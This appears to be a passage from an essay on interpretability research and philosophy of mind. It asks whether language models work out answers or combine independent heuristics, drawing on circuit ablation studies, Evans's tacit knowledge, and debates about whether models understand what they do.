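In the adding case, A raises the logit by 1 whether or not B is working. In the other case, A raises it by 1 without B and by 3 with B, so A's effect depends on B. A negative result would mean that each part matters less when the other is working.

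The rule machine produces the numbers in the adding case. The sum 95 gets one point from the last-digit rule alone, one from the size rule alone, and two from both together.

The formula can mislead if we use accuracy instead of logits. If the rule machine breaks ties at random, it gets 36 + 59 right 0.5% of the time with neither rule, 5% with only the last-digit rule, 11% with only the size rule and 100% with both. The formula then gives about 84 percentage points, even though the rules still only add points to the scores. This is because the machine prints the sum with the highest score, whether it leads by one point or fifty.

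Logits aren't a perfect measure either. A transformer rescales the residual stream before converting it into logits, and the amount of rescaling depends on everything in the stream. Parts whose contributions to the stream simply add up can therefore still have a small joint effect on the logits.

A joint effect doesn't rule out lookup. Suppose one mechanism in the table of sums selects the row and another selects the column, and an answer gets a point only when both have selected its cell. The score is 0 with neither mechanism, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so the joint effect is 1. A relay is better evidence that a system works out its answers, provided that later parts read a partial result and not just a copy of an input. A relay also satisfies the stricter version of the proposal about thought, which requires states to change one another on the way to the answer.

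Testing every pair of parts would be slow. The 3,200 most important neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B form 5,118,400 pairs, and each pair needs its own run for every problem. Testing groups, such as the neurons for the last digit and those for the size of the answer, would be more practical.

### Parts that cover for one another

Researchers usually ablate one part, or one group of parts, at a time. If the parts' contributions only add, the drop in the logit equals what the missing part contributed. But if another part compensates for the missing one, the drop will be smaller than that contribution.

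McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that this happens in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

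For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The two would be equal if the layers' contributions simply added. If later layers depended on the ablated one, the total effect should be larger, because the ablation would disrupt them as well. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the *hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

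Late MLP layers also made up part of the loss. They normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The formula for joint effects can reveal this kind of compensation. Suppose A normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit and B adds 2, or 9 when A is missing. Switching off A lowers the logit by only 3, from 12 to 9, which makes A look unimportant. The joint effect is 12 − 10 − 9 + 0 = −7.

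This model compensates even though DeepMind trained it without *dropout*, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout was why models learn to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network, which would make substitutes useful.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of redundancy, in which several circuits for one task coexist during normal operation. They mainly studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Their automatic search found two circuits that each got every sentence right with all the network's other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. In 20 searches that discouraged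 reusing connections, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues propose that a task can have several circuits because different sets of parts can add up to the same total. Suppose that six parts add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the right answer's logit, and that a total of 10 is enough for the network to answer correctly. The parts that add 4 and 6 are enough, and so are those that add 2, 3 and 5. A real network has many more parts, so it has many more such combinations. This explanation requires only that the parts' contributions add up, so finding several circuits for a task doesn't show that the parts interact.

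However, the two circuits aren't simply spare copies. When the researchers removed either circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though over 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The search favoured circuits whose removal would do this much damage, and the remaining connections may also have interfered with the surviving circuit.

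The most puzzling result involves three connections that form a chain from the input to the output, through one MLP layer and one attention head. On their own, they get 86.7% of sentences right. Removing any one of them from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8–99.9%, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. For the last two connections in the chain, the formula gives

100 − 99.8 − 99.9 + 31.6 = −68.1 percentage points.

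Someone who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But these figures measure accuracy, and accuracy made the rule machine's rules seem to interact when they didn't. The figures therefore don't show a joint effect on the logits. It is also unclear why a chain would still work with one link broken but not with two.

Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of redundancy is common in language models, where several groups of mechanisms can each do a task and the model can do without any one of them. Other results suggest that redundancy varies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 circuits from five models, and removing a circuit's connections always reduced accuracy to less than 1%. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuits that four models use to process whether something is animate, then searched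 again and found almost nothing that could replace them. They may have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

Different circuits may also handle different versions of a task. When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits separately for each order of the names in a sentence, they found ones that avoided all three connections in the chain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that combining varied examples can blend several mechanisms into one apparent circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for problems with three operands (the items that an operation combines) also worked for problems with two, but the circuit for two operands didn't work for three.

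### A language with a hundred sentences

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem in the 1980s. People understand sentences they have never heard before, apparently by using rules they can't state. Some philosophers called this *tacit knowledge* and asked what could make it true that a speaker uses one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results.

Gareth Evans (1981) imagined a language of 100 sentences, formed by combining each of ten names with each of ten predicates. For example, the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald. One speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for understanding each sentence. Another might have 20 underlying states, one for each word. Two of these states would explain how the speaker understands any given sentence, and each state would help to explain ten sentences.

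Both speakers understand all 100 sentences, but *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes two kinds of evidence that Evans thought could tell them apart. The first is how they learn, since a speaker with a state for each word who has learned *Fa* and *Gb* should also understand *Fb*. The second is which sentences they lose after an injury. If the injury destroys this speaker's state for *a*, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other 90, whereas the list speaker loses only one sentence for each state destroyed.

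Martin Davies (1987) developed this idea into a requirement that a common causal state underlie each group of related abilities. Ablating a heuristic is a similar test. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated arithmetic heuristics, performance fell more on problems that fit the missing rule, as expected, but the loss was only partial, unlike in Evans's example.

Even if removing a state disrupted exactly the cases that use it, this would show only that many cases depend on that state. In the rule machine, removing one last-digit rule affects all 100 sums that use it, but the rules never affect one another.

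Evans's states for *F* and *a* have a joint effect, because neither alone is enough for understanding *Fa*. But Evans says little about how they combine. Wright points out that a theory of this language needs 21 rules, one for each of the 20 words and one for combining a name with a predicate, while Evans counts only 20 states.

Davies recognised that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, summarises one of his examples. A speaker stores 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with one nutrient supplying the rows and another the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a word. This looks like the loss of a single state for that word, but the nutrient has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. The table of sums could mislead in the same way if each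 row had its own power cable, since cutting the cable for row 36 would affect all 100 sums that begin with 36.

Davies therefore adds a test of how the speaker revises what they know. Suppose *a* turns out to refer to Harry instead of John. A speaker with a state for each word can correct all ten sentences with one change, while the speaker with the grid has to change ten cells. Activation patching resembles this test because it replaces the content of a state instead of destroying it. The blog post questions whether revision solves the problem, since some other arrangement unrelated to meaning might also produce the right pattern of revision.

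Budding (2025) applies Davies's account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. In the main example, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave the new location in response to reworded prompts, and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had memorised a separate answer to each prompt, the edit should have changed only one of them. Budding regards this result as convincing but preliminary evidence that the answers have a common cause.

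Davies denied that neural networks with distributed activity could have tacit knowledge. The word "coffee", for instance, produces different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single feature that always triggers the same process. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to similar processing.

Tacit knowledge in this sense is still much less than belief. Evans compares it to the state of a rat that avoids a food that has made it ill. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, warn the family about it, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. In Wright's summary, the belief is "at the service of indefinitely many potential projects". Sharing a state among tasks therefore brings it somewhat closer to belief, but three or four tasks is still far from indefinitely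 many.

### Two reasons for going to the office

All these tests assume that a network has separate states to remove or revise. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some networks have no such states. In their view, the everyday idea of belief requires states that are separable, have a meaning and cause behaviour. For example, Alice might have two reasons to go to the office: to send some emails and to talk to a research assistant. We ordinarily think she could have both reasons but go because of only one.

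Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true, and trained another on the same statements plus one more. The two networks had different weights throughout, and no separate part of the second network stored the extra statement. When either network judged a statement, everything it had learned was involved at once, so the researchers thought it made no sense to ask which stored item had caused the answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

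Stich later said the argument applies to "certain sorts of connectionist models", meaning certain neural networks. Egan (1995) defended everyday psychology against the argument without denying that everyday psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour.

More recent research shows that a distributed network can have separable states. A state can be a direction in the activity of many neurons, so it doesn't need its own neuron or weight. In Othello-GPT, researchers could edit the state for one square of the board, and the predicted moves changed to match. Spreading information across a network's weights therefore doesn't rule out separable states, though this result doesn't show that the model has beliefs.

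Alice's two reasons also resemble Claude's two routes from Dallas to Austin. Switching off one route might not change the answer even if that route normally produced it, just as Alice might have gone to the office without any emails to send. McGrath and colleagues describe the same difficulty in identifying which part of a network is responsible for an answer when another part would have replaced it. Measuring each part's direct effect helps because it shows what the part adds while the whole network is working, but it doesn't capture what the part contributes through later layers.

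### Processes with no shorter description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between two types of theory in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). A Type 1 theory explains what a system computes and why, without depending on the steps it takes. For some problems, the best we can have is a Type 2 theory, because the solution comes from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's main example was protein folding, where many forces act on the protein and a simplified theory might leave out one that becomes decisive.

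A bag of heuristics does not need a Type 2 theory if its contributions only add up, because there is no interaction to describe and a list of rules with their weights is enough. The rule machine even has a Type 1 theory, since a few sentences explain what its rules compute and why exactly one sum gets both points. A network would need a Type 2 theory if its answers depended on thousands of joint effects and no shorter account could predict them.

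Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't prove that none exists. For example, a list of rules for the neurons in the small networks that learned modular addition would leave out the method based on circles.

### Grading the findings

The researchers who studied arithmetic and Othello didn't sort their findings into these four grades, so the verdicts below are inferences from their results.

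| Finding | Grade | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct heuristics in Llama | Adding | Moderate: their values favour matching answers, but joint effects are unmeasured |
| Indirect heuristics in Llama | Possibly relay | Weak: the later steps are untraced |
| Addition neurons in Llama | Joint effect, relay and sharing | Strong, especially for relay and sharing |
| Othello board | Relay | Strong for relay; sharing between tasks is untested |

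Direct heuristics are the closest match to the rule machine. This conclusion is provisional because later layers can also read these neurons' output, and the hydra effect shows that later layers sometimes respond when an earlier contribution is missing. Researchers could test it by switching off the last-digit neurons and the size neurons, separately and together, and measuring the right answer's logit. If switching off both groups changes the logit by about the sum of the separate changes, that would support the view that their contributions add.

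The two numbers in the problem interact one step earlier, because a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 depends on both of them. But they are inputs to a single heuristic, so their interaction doesn't show that one heuristic affects another.

Indirect heuristics would be relays if later neurons used the features they write. To test this, researchers could replace one indirect neuron's activity with its activity on another problem and find which later neurons respond. They could then repeat the replacement while holding those later neurons at their original values, and check whether the effect on the answer disappears.

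The addition neurons show several grades within one calculation. Suppose a neuron computes 2 from the starting time and 3 from the number of hours to add, then multiplies them. Its activity is 6, or 0 if either value is set to 0. Applying the formula to this activity instead of the logit gives a joint effect of 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. The neurons' outputs then add up to a sum that later layers use. Feucht and colleagues could copy this sum between questions about months and plain addition problems, which is direct evidence of both relay and sharing.

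Several tasks can use the same neurons without sharing a state, because the neurons' activity might have a different role in each task. For example, many of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found important in all three formats didn't follow exactly the same rules in each. Evidence for sharing is stronger when researchers can copy a state from one task to another and correctly predict the new answer, as Feucht and colleagues did.

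Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a relay because later neurons use it to compute which moves are legal. This is true even if the contributions of the early heuristics that build the representation mostly add together.

Some of the early neurons also have joint effects. One helps mark C4 as "yours" after a move on A4, but another prevents this if B4 is empty. Suppose the marking neuron alone raises the score for "yours" by 1 and the blocking neuron cancels this increase. The score is then 1 with only the marking neuron and 0 with neither neuron, only the blocking neuron, or both, so the joint effect is −1.

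Many later neurons use the state of the same square to check for different moves, but they all serve a single task, predicting a legal move. To test whether different tasks use the same internal board state, researchers could also train the model to predict the final score, then edit that state and see whether both predictions change to match.

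## Can a collection of heuristics amount to understanding?

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer wants to know whether the model understands the problem, and may not care which of its internal states interact. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model can understand a problem even if it relies on a collection of heuristics.

Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an unexpected diagnosis. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help the doctor, because that is equally true when its diagnosis is absurd. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark is more informative, but this case is unusual, and the doctor can't tell which past cases resemble it without knowing what the disease is. The doctor needs to know whether the process behind the answer reflects how the disease works. They think anyone who tries to draw this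 distinction in purely statistical terms will end up reinventing the concept of understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes on a shared table, add their own and go home. The days correspond to layers and the table to the residual stream. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, and if a few jurors had stayed away, others would have done their work. They call this arrangement *polyphony*, meaning that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality combine, compete and replace one another.

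We usually assume that a person's understanding has a single source. Someone who can explain long division can probably also do it and spot mistakes in it. In a polyphonic system, these abilities may depend on separate mechanisms, as when Claude described a method of addition that it hadn't used.

### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann base their account on *sound circuitry*. A model's circuitry is sound for a task to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its internal states must correspond, and not by accident, to the things that matter for the task and to how those things depend on one another. The circuitry must also use this correspondence in a way that would reliably give correct answers over a stated range of cases.

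One of their examples comes from the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested checking for decreased appetite instead, which fits a bile duct or gallbladder problem. This supports trusting Claude on similar cases, but not on medicine in general.

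Having sound circuitry isn't enough, because the model also has to use it. Queloz and Beckmann set four conditions:

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has nothing suitable to use | A network that has only memorised its training sums |
| Recruited | Suitable circuitry stays inactive | An arithmetic heuristic that misses some of the problems it should cover |
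| Correctly applied | The circuitry works from the wrong information | The taxi model, which has an accurate map but loses its place |
| In control | Other mechanisms outweigh it | A model that judges an argument by whether its premises sound true |

In the last example, researchers found a circuit that correctly judged whether a logical argument was valid, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that began with "All apples are vegetations". In a similar case, models made mistakes matching brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

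Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry determines the answer. Patchy performance could come from a lack of either. A model that lacks depth needs to learn something new, while one that lacks hold needs to make better use of what it has already learned.

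### When do heuristics add up to a method?

A teacher who discovers that a pupil adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problems. Queloz and Beckmann warn against drawing the same conclusion about a model whenever researchers find a simple heuristic in it. A heuristic that would be unreliable by itself may be part of sound circuitry, so an answer that depends partly on it can still have a sound basis. They call overlooking this the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*.

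For example, when Claude added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so combining the two results gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The combination stops working for larger sums. If the estimate can be off by 4%, the error for a sum near 95 is less than 4, so the last digit is enough to correct it. For a sum near 950, the error can be about 38 in either direction, which leaves seven or eight numbers with the right last digit. More rules about the last digit wouldn't help, but a rule about the tens digit would. Whether heuristics form a sound method therefore depends on the range of problems and on whether each heuristic rules out answers that the others allow.

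Claude's rough estimate and incomplete last-digit rule both pointed towards the right answer, but the pupil's rule can lead to a wrong one. If Ann has 8 apples, which is 3 more than Ben has, a pupil following the rule would add and get 11, although Ben has 5. Other mechanisms could outweigh this rule, but they couldn't make it a useful part of the method.

Queloz and Beckmann are right that finding a heuristic doesn't rule out understanding. To establish understanding, researchers also have to find what makes up for the heuristic's weaknesses. They have partly done this for Llama's arithmetic, where several rules support each answer. But the labels for those rules allow many exceptions, so we don't know how often the rules correct one another's mistakes and how often they only outweigh them.

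### Does reliability show that states interact?

A model can meet Queloz and Beckmann's conditions without having internal states that affect one another. The rules in the rule machine from the opening section only add points, so its partial results don't affect one another. The machine is still sound for numbers up to 99, because those partial results correspond to real features of the sum and always lead to the right answer.

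Even the table of sums might qualify, since its rows, columns and cells correspond to the two numbers and their sum. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the table doesn't use the relationships between sums, such as the fact that 36 + 60 is one more than 36 + 59. They could also say that the table has a kind of understanding that is firm but has almost no depth. Either way, a machine's reliability doesn't show whether its states interact, because all three adding machines are perfectly reliable.

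Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, make a similar point with two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers trained the other to copy that skull in the standard way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors.

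The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and later neurons build on it. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the copy distorted the whole picture.

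These networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues offer them only as an analogy for language models. But they show that networks with the same outputs can be organised differently inside. That difference could matter when someone wants to change a network or teach it something new.

### Fractured understanding

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation *fractured*, because separate pieces do work that one shared piece could do, and *entangled*, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. Interaction between parts is therefore not always a sign of intelligence. The copy's parts interact a great deal, which is one reason small changes ruin the picture.

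The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, and they interpret the heuristics found in arithmetic and Othello as examples. When they tested GPT-3, it correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. It gave the same answers in all three trials of each question. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for office supplies and animals. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but they point out that a model with better answers could still be fractured internally, as with the copied skull.

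The chicken example is weaker evidence than Kumar and colleagues suggest. GPT-3 might have used a single adding circuit and given it the wrong numbers, which Queloz and Beckmann would describe as applying sound circuitry incorrectly. Only examining the model's internals could show whether it did. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama used the same small group of neurons to add months, hours and plain numbers, so that skill is less fractured than Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis may still be right about other skills.

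In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) is more willing to credit networks with understanding. On this account, a system understands something to the extent that it contains a model that captures real patterns and makes reliable predictions from them. A description captures a real pattern only if it is shorter than a list of all the cases, so memorising the cases doesn't count.

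Freeborn illustrates the account with two systems trained on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky on different dates. It reproduced the observations, including the periods when Mars seems to move backwards, but it had no representation of an orbit. The other fitted an elliptical orbit and calculated the position from it. It estimated the planet's year at 687.05 days and the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 days and 0.093. But Freeborn had built the assumption of an ellipse into the second system, so it didn't learn from the data that the orbit is elliptical.

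According to Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis*, networks usually end up more like the first system. They capture real patterns with a patchwork of local rules instead of a few general principles. Training can find patchworks easily, and once one works well enough, there is little pressure to replace it. Freeborn cites Llama's bag of heuristics as a case of partial understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something was once whole. The dispute is partly about words, but the two accounts also measure different things. Freeborn borrows a test of unity from the philosophy of science, which a theory passes if evidence for one part supports the other parts. The rule machine does badly on this test because someone wrote each rule separately, so handling the last digits 6 and 9 correctly is no evidence of how it handles 4 and 7. Queloz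 and Beckmann could still call the machine sound, since every rule is right.

Freeborn's account better distinguishes the rule machine from the table, because the rule machine's entries can be described much more briefly. But we can't tell from compression or soundness whether the machine's states affect one another.

### Potemkin understanding

A more sceptical view is that language models only appear to understand. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this appearance after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

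Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. Nobody can test every possible use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal it. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. Anyone who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept, provided they could misunderstand it only in the ways people do. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong.

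They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. They also did badly at judging whether given examples fitted the concept, and were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The reported failure rate for this task is 55% because it uses a scale where 100% means guessing.

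In a well-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then paired "out" with "soft" when completing a poem, but when asked, it correctly said that the words don't rhyme.

In another test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. Their judgments contradicted their original answers about 11% of the time on average, with a rate of about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. This suggests that inconsistency varies a lot between models, so the 2025 results may not describe current ones.

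Queloz and Beckmann object that GPT-4o had relevant knowledge, not just an empty façade of understanding, because it could explain the rule and recognise the mistake. But that knowledge didn't control what it wrote. The behaviour alone can't show whether the circuitry for writing rhymes was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

That is a fair objection to the word "potemkin", but the argument about exams still holds. If separate mechanisms handle explaining and doing, we learn less from a model's good explanation than from a person's. Queloz and Beckmann agree. The argument is weaker in assuming that people who understand a concept wouldn't make such mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of errors that seem inhuman, but people who know a rule also make mistakes when they apply it, so scores from people on the same tasks would have been more convincing.

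In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does, so even consistent answers wouldn't be enough. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, and because people use words meaningfully, the resulting text can look meaningful even if meaning plays no part in how the model works.

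Experiments that edit a model's internal states seem to provide such explanations. We can predict Othello-GPT's moves after an edit by treating one of its states as meaning "this disc is mine". But this reply works better for Othello and sums than for medicine. A list of Othello moves fully determines the board, whereas a preeclampsia feature might track only how people write about the disease. Freeborn therefore asks separately whether a model understands language and whether this gives it an understanding of the world that language describes.

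### Are heuristics all there is?

Some interpretability researchers have proposed that a network contains only heuristics and needs nothing else. On this view, every forward pass consists of many simple functions, with later ones using the results of earlier ones. Chaining enough of them together could produce anything we would call reasoning. To explain an answer, researchers would only have to find the heuristics that produced it, without first cataloguing everything the model can represent.

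Critics complain that no evidence could count against this proposal. If the bag can be as large as we like, any computation, including the schoolbook adder, breaks down into simple functions that feed into one another. Supporters accept this but also claim that people will be able to understand the pieces, which evidence could disprove. That may not be enough, because we could understand every piece, such as each gate in the parallel adder, and still miss what the whole does. To make the proposal testable, its supporters would have to set limits, such as how many earlier heuristics each one can depend on. The evidence is also biased, since researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures.

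GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, shows how hard this question is to settle. When it writes out its steps, the model is unusually good at shifts of 13, which are common online, as we would expect if it relied on rules for familiar cases. But it is also better at very short shifts than at most longer ones, even though short shifts aren't especially common. This suggests that it moves letters one place at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. A supporter of the heuristics view could say that "move one place" is also a heuristic, which the model applies repeatedly.

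If one rule can use another's result, the network can contain composed intermediate states, so it is no longer a bag of independent rules. The disagreement is then mostly about the word "heuristic". The proposal may be true if "heuristic" is used this broadly, but it then leaves open whether a model looks up its answers or works them out.

### How people do small sums

People also use a mixture of methods for arithmetic, and we don't usually conclude from this that they don't understand it. Adults seem to remember the answers to many simple problems instead of working them out.

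Some of the evidence is that both children and adults take longer to solve problems with larger numbers, such as 8 + 7, than problems like 2 + 3. Psychologists call this the *problem-size effect*. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman found that six-year-olds took about 0.4 seconds longer for each increase of 1 in the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. For adults, the increase was only about 0.02 seconds, which is much too fast for silent counting. Groen and Parkman considered the possibility that adults remember the answer 95% of the time and count the other 5%, since 5% of 0.4 seconds is 0.02 seconds. Later researchers suggested that larger problems are also harder to remember, because people practise them less and confuse them with similar problems.

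The mistakes people make also suggest that they recall answers from memory. Adults who get 7 × 8 wrong often say 48 or 63, which are the answers to 6 × 8 and 7 × 9. A slip in counting would be more likely to give a number close to 56. People also mix up operations, for example by answering 12 to 3 + 4.

Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that children use several methods to add. Their average times fitted the theory that they counted up from the larger number, but they reported doing so on only about a third of the problems. At other times they remembered the answer, counted from 1, split the problem into easier parts or guessed. Averaging the times hid this variety. Averaging over many prompts can similarly make several mechanisms in a neural network look like one circuit.

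In Siegler's theory, a child gives a remembered answer if the memory is strong enough and otherwise works the answer out. Each answer the child works out strengthens the memory for next time, so the procedure gradually builds a table of remembered answers.

### Do adults really remember 3 + 2?

Catherine Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and their colleagues doubt that adults remember the answers to the smallest sums. In a 2013 study, Barrouillet and Thevenot timed 91 adults adding numbers from 1 to 4. Response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, although most psychologists had assumed that people knew these answers by heart. The researchers proposed that years of practice turn counting into an automatic procedure that is too fast for people to notice. If so, people may say they remembered an answer when they worked it out, which would make their reports on this point no more reliable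 than Claude's.

Michel Fayol and Thevenot had found related evidence in 2012. Showing people the arithmetic sign slightly before the numbers made them faster at addition and subtraction, but not at multiplication. This makes sense if the sign starts a procedure for addition and subtraction, while people recall multiplication answers from memory.

Jamie Campbell and other critics think memory can still explain the results, because response times could rise if people remember some small sums better than others. They also argue that if people use one procedure for all small sums, practising some should make them faster at the others. In experiments, Campbell and colleagues found this effect for adding 0, where people probably do follow a rule, but not for other small additions. A supporter of fast counting could reply that the procedure may already be as fast as it can get, but people have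 had plenty of practice at adding 0 too, and they still improved.

The dispute is unresolved, but either answer is compatible with understanding addition. People who add by the schoolbook method can recall 6 + 9 from memory and still work out 36 + 59. The same should apply to a model that remembers small sums and uses them in a longer calculation.

### Checking a remembered answer

People can also check and correct what they remember. Someone who remembers 7 × 8 as 54 can start from 7 × 7 = 49, add another 7 and get 56 instead. This ability seems to be a large part of why we say people understand arithmetic even when they answer from memory.

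Beckmann and Queloz (2025) made a similar comparison in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They accepted that people rely on shortcuts and competing processes, but argued that people can override these and look for simpler principles behind many facts. They thought models lacked this tendency, and concluded that a model's genuine understanding couldn't be trusted as much as a person's if it was buried among heuristics. In their 2026 paper, they are more positive about the mixture because heuristics can correct one another, but they still say that people coordinate their abilities more reliably than current models do.

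In a single forward pass, a model has limited room to check its work. Later layers can correct earlier ones, as they do when Othello-GPT's earlier layers assign a disc to the wrong player, but the model can't finish an answer, notice a problem and start again, as it can when it writes out its reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment that compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The base model already had patterns of activity for planning, checking and backtracking, but it didn't use them at the right times. The researchers closed most of the gap between the two models by using a simple classifier to choose which of these steps to take next.

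GPT-4o's failed rhyme may be a small example of the same problem. It could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but it didn't use this knowledge until someone asked. People are often careless in this way too, so models differ from people in degree, and the difference probably shrinks as developers train models to check their work.

A check is most useful when it doesn't depend on whatever caused the mistake. Someone who misremembers 7 × 8 can add seven eights without relying on the faulty memory. A model can write out the same additions, but its check might use the circuitry that produced the original error. Even if the model corrects its answer, we would have to trace both calculations inside it to find out whether it used an independent method.
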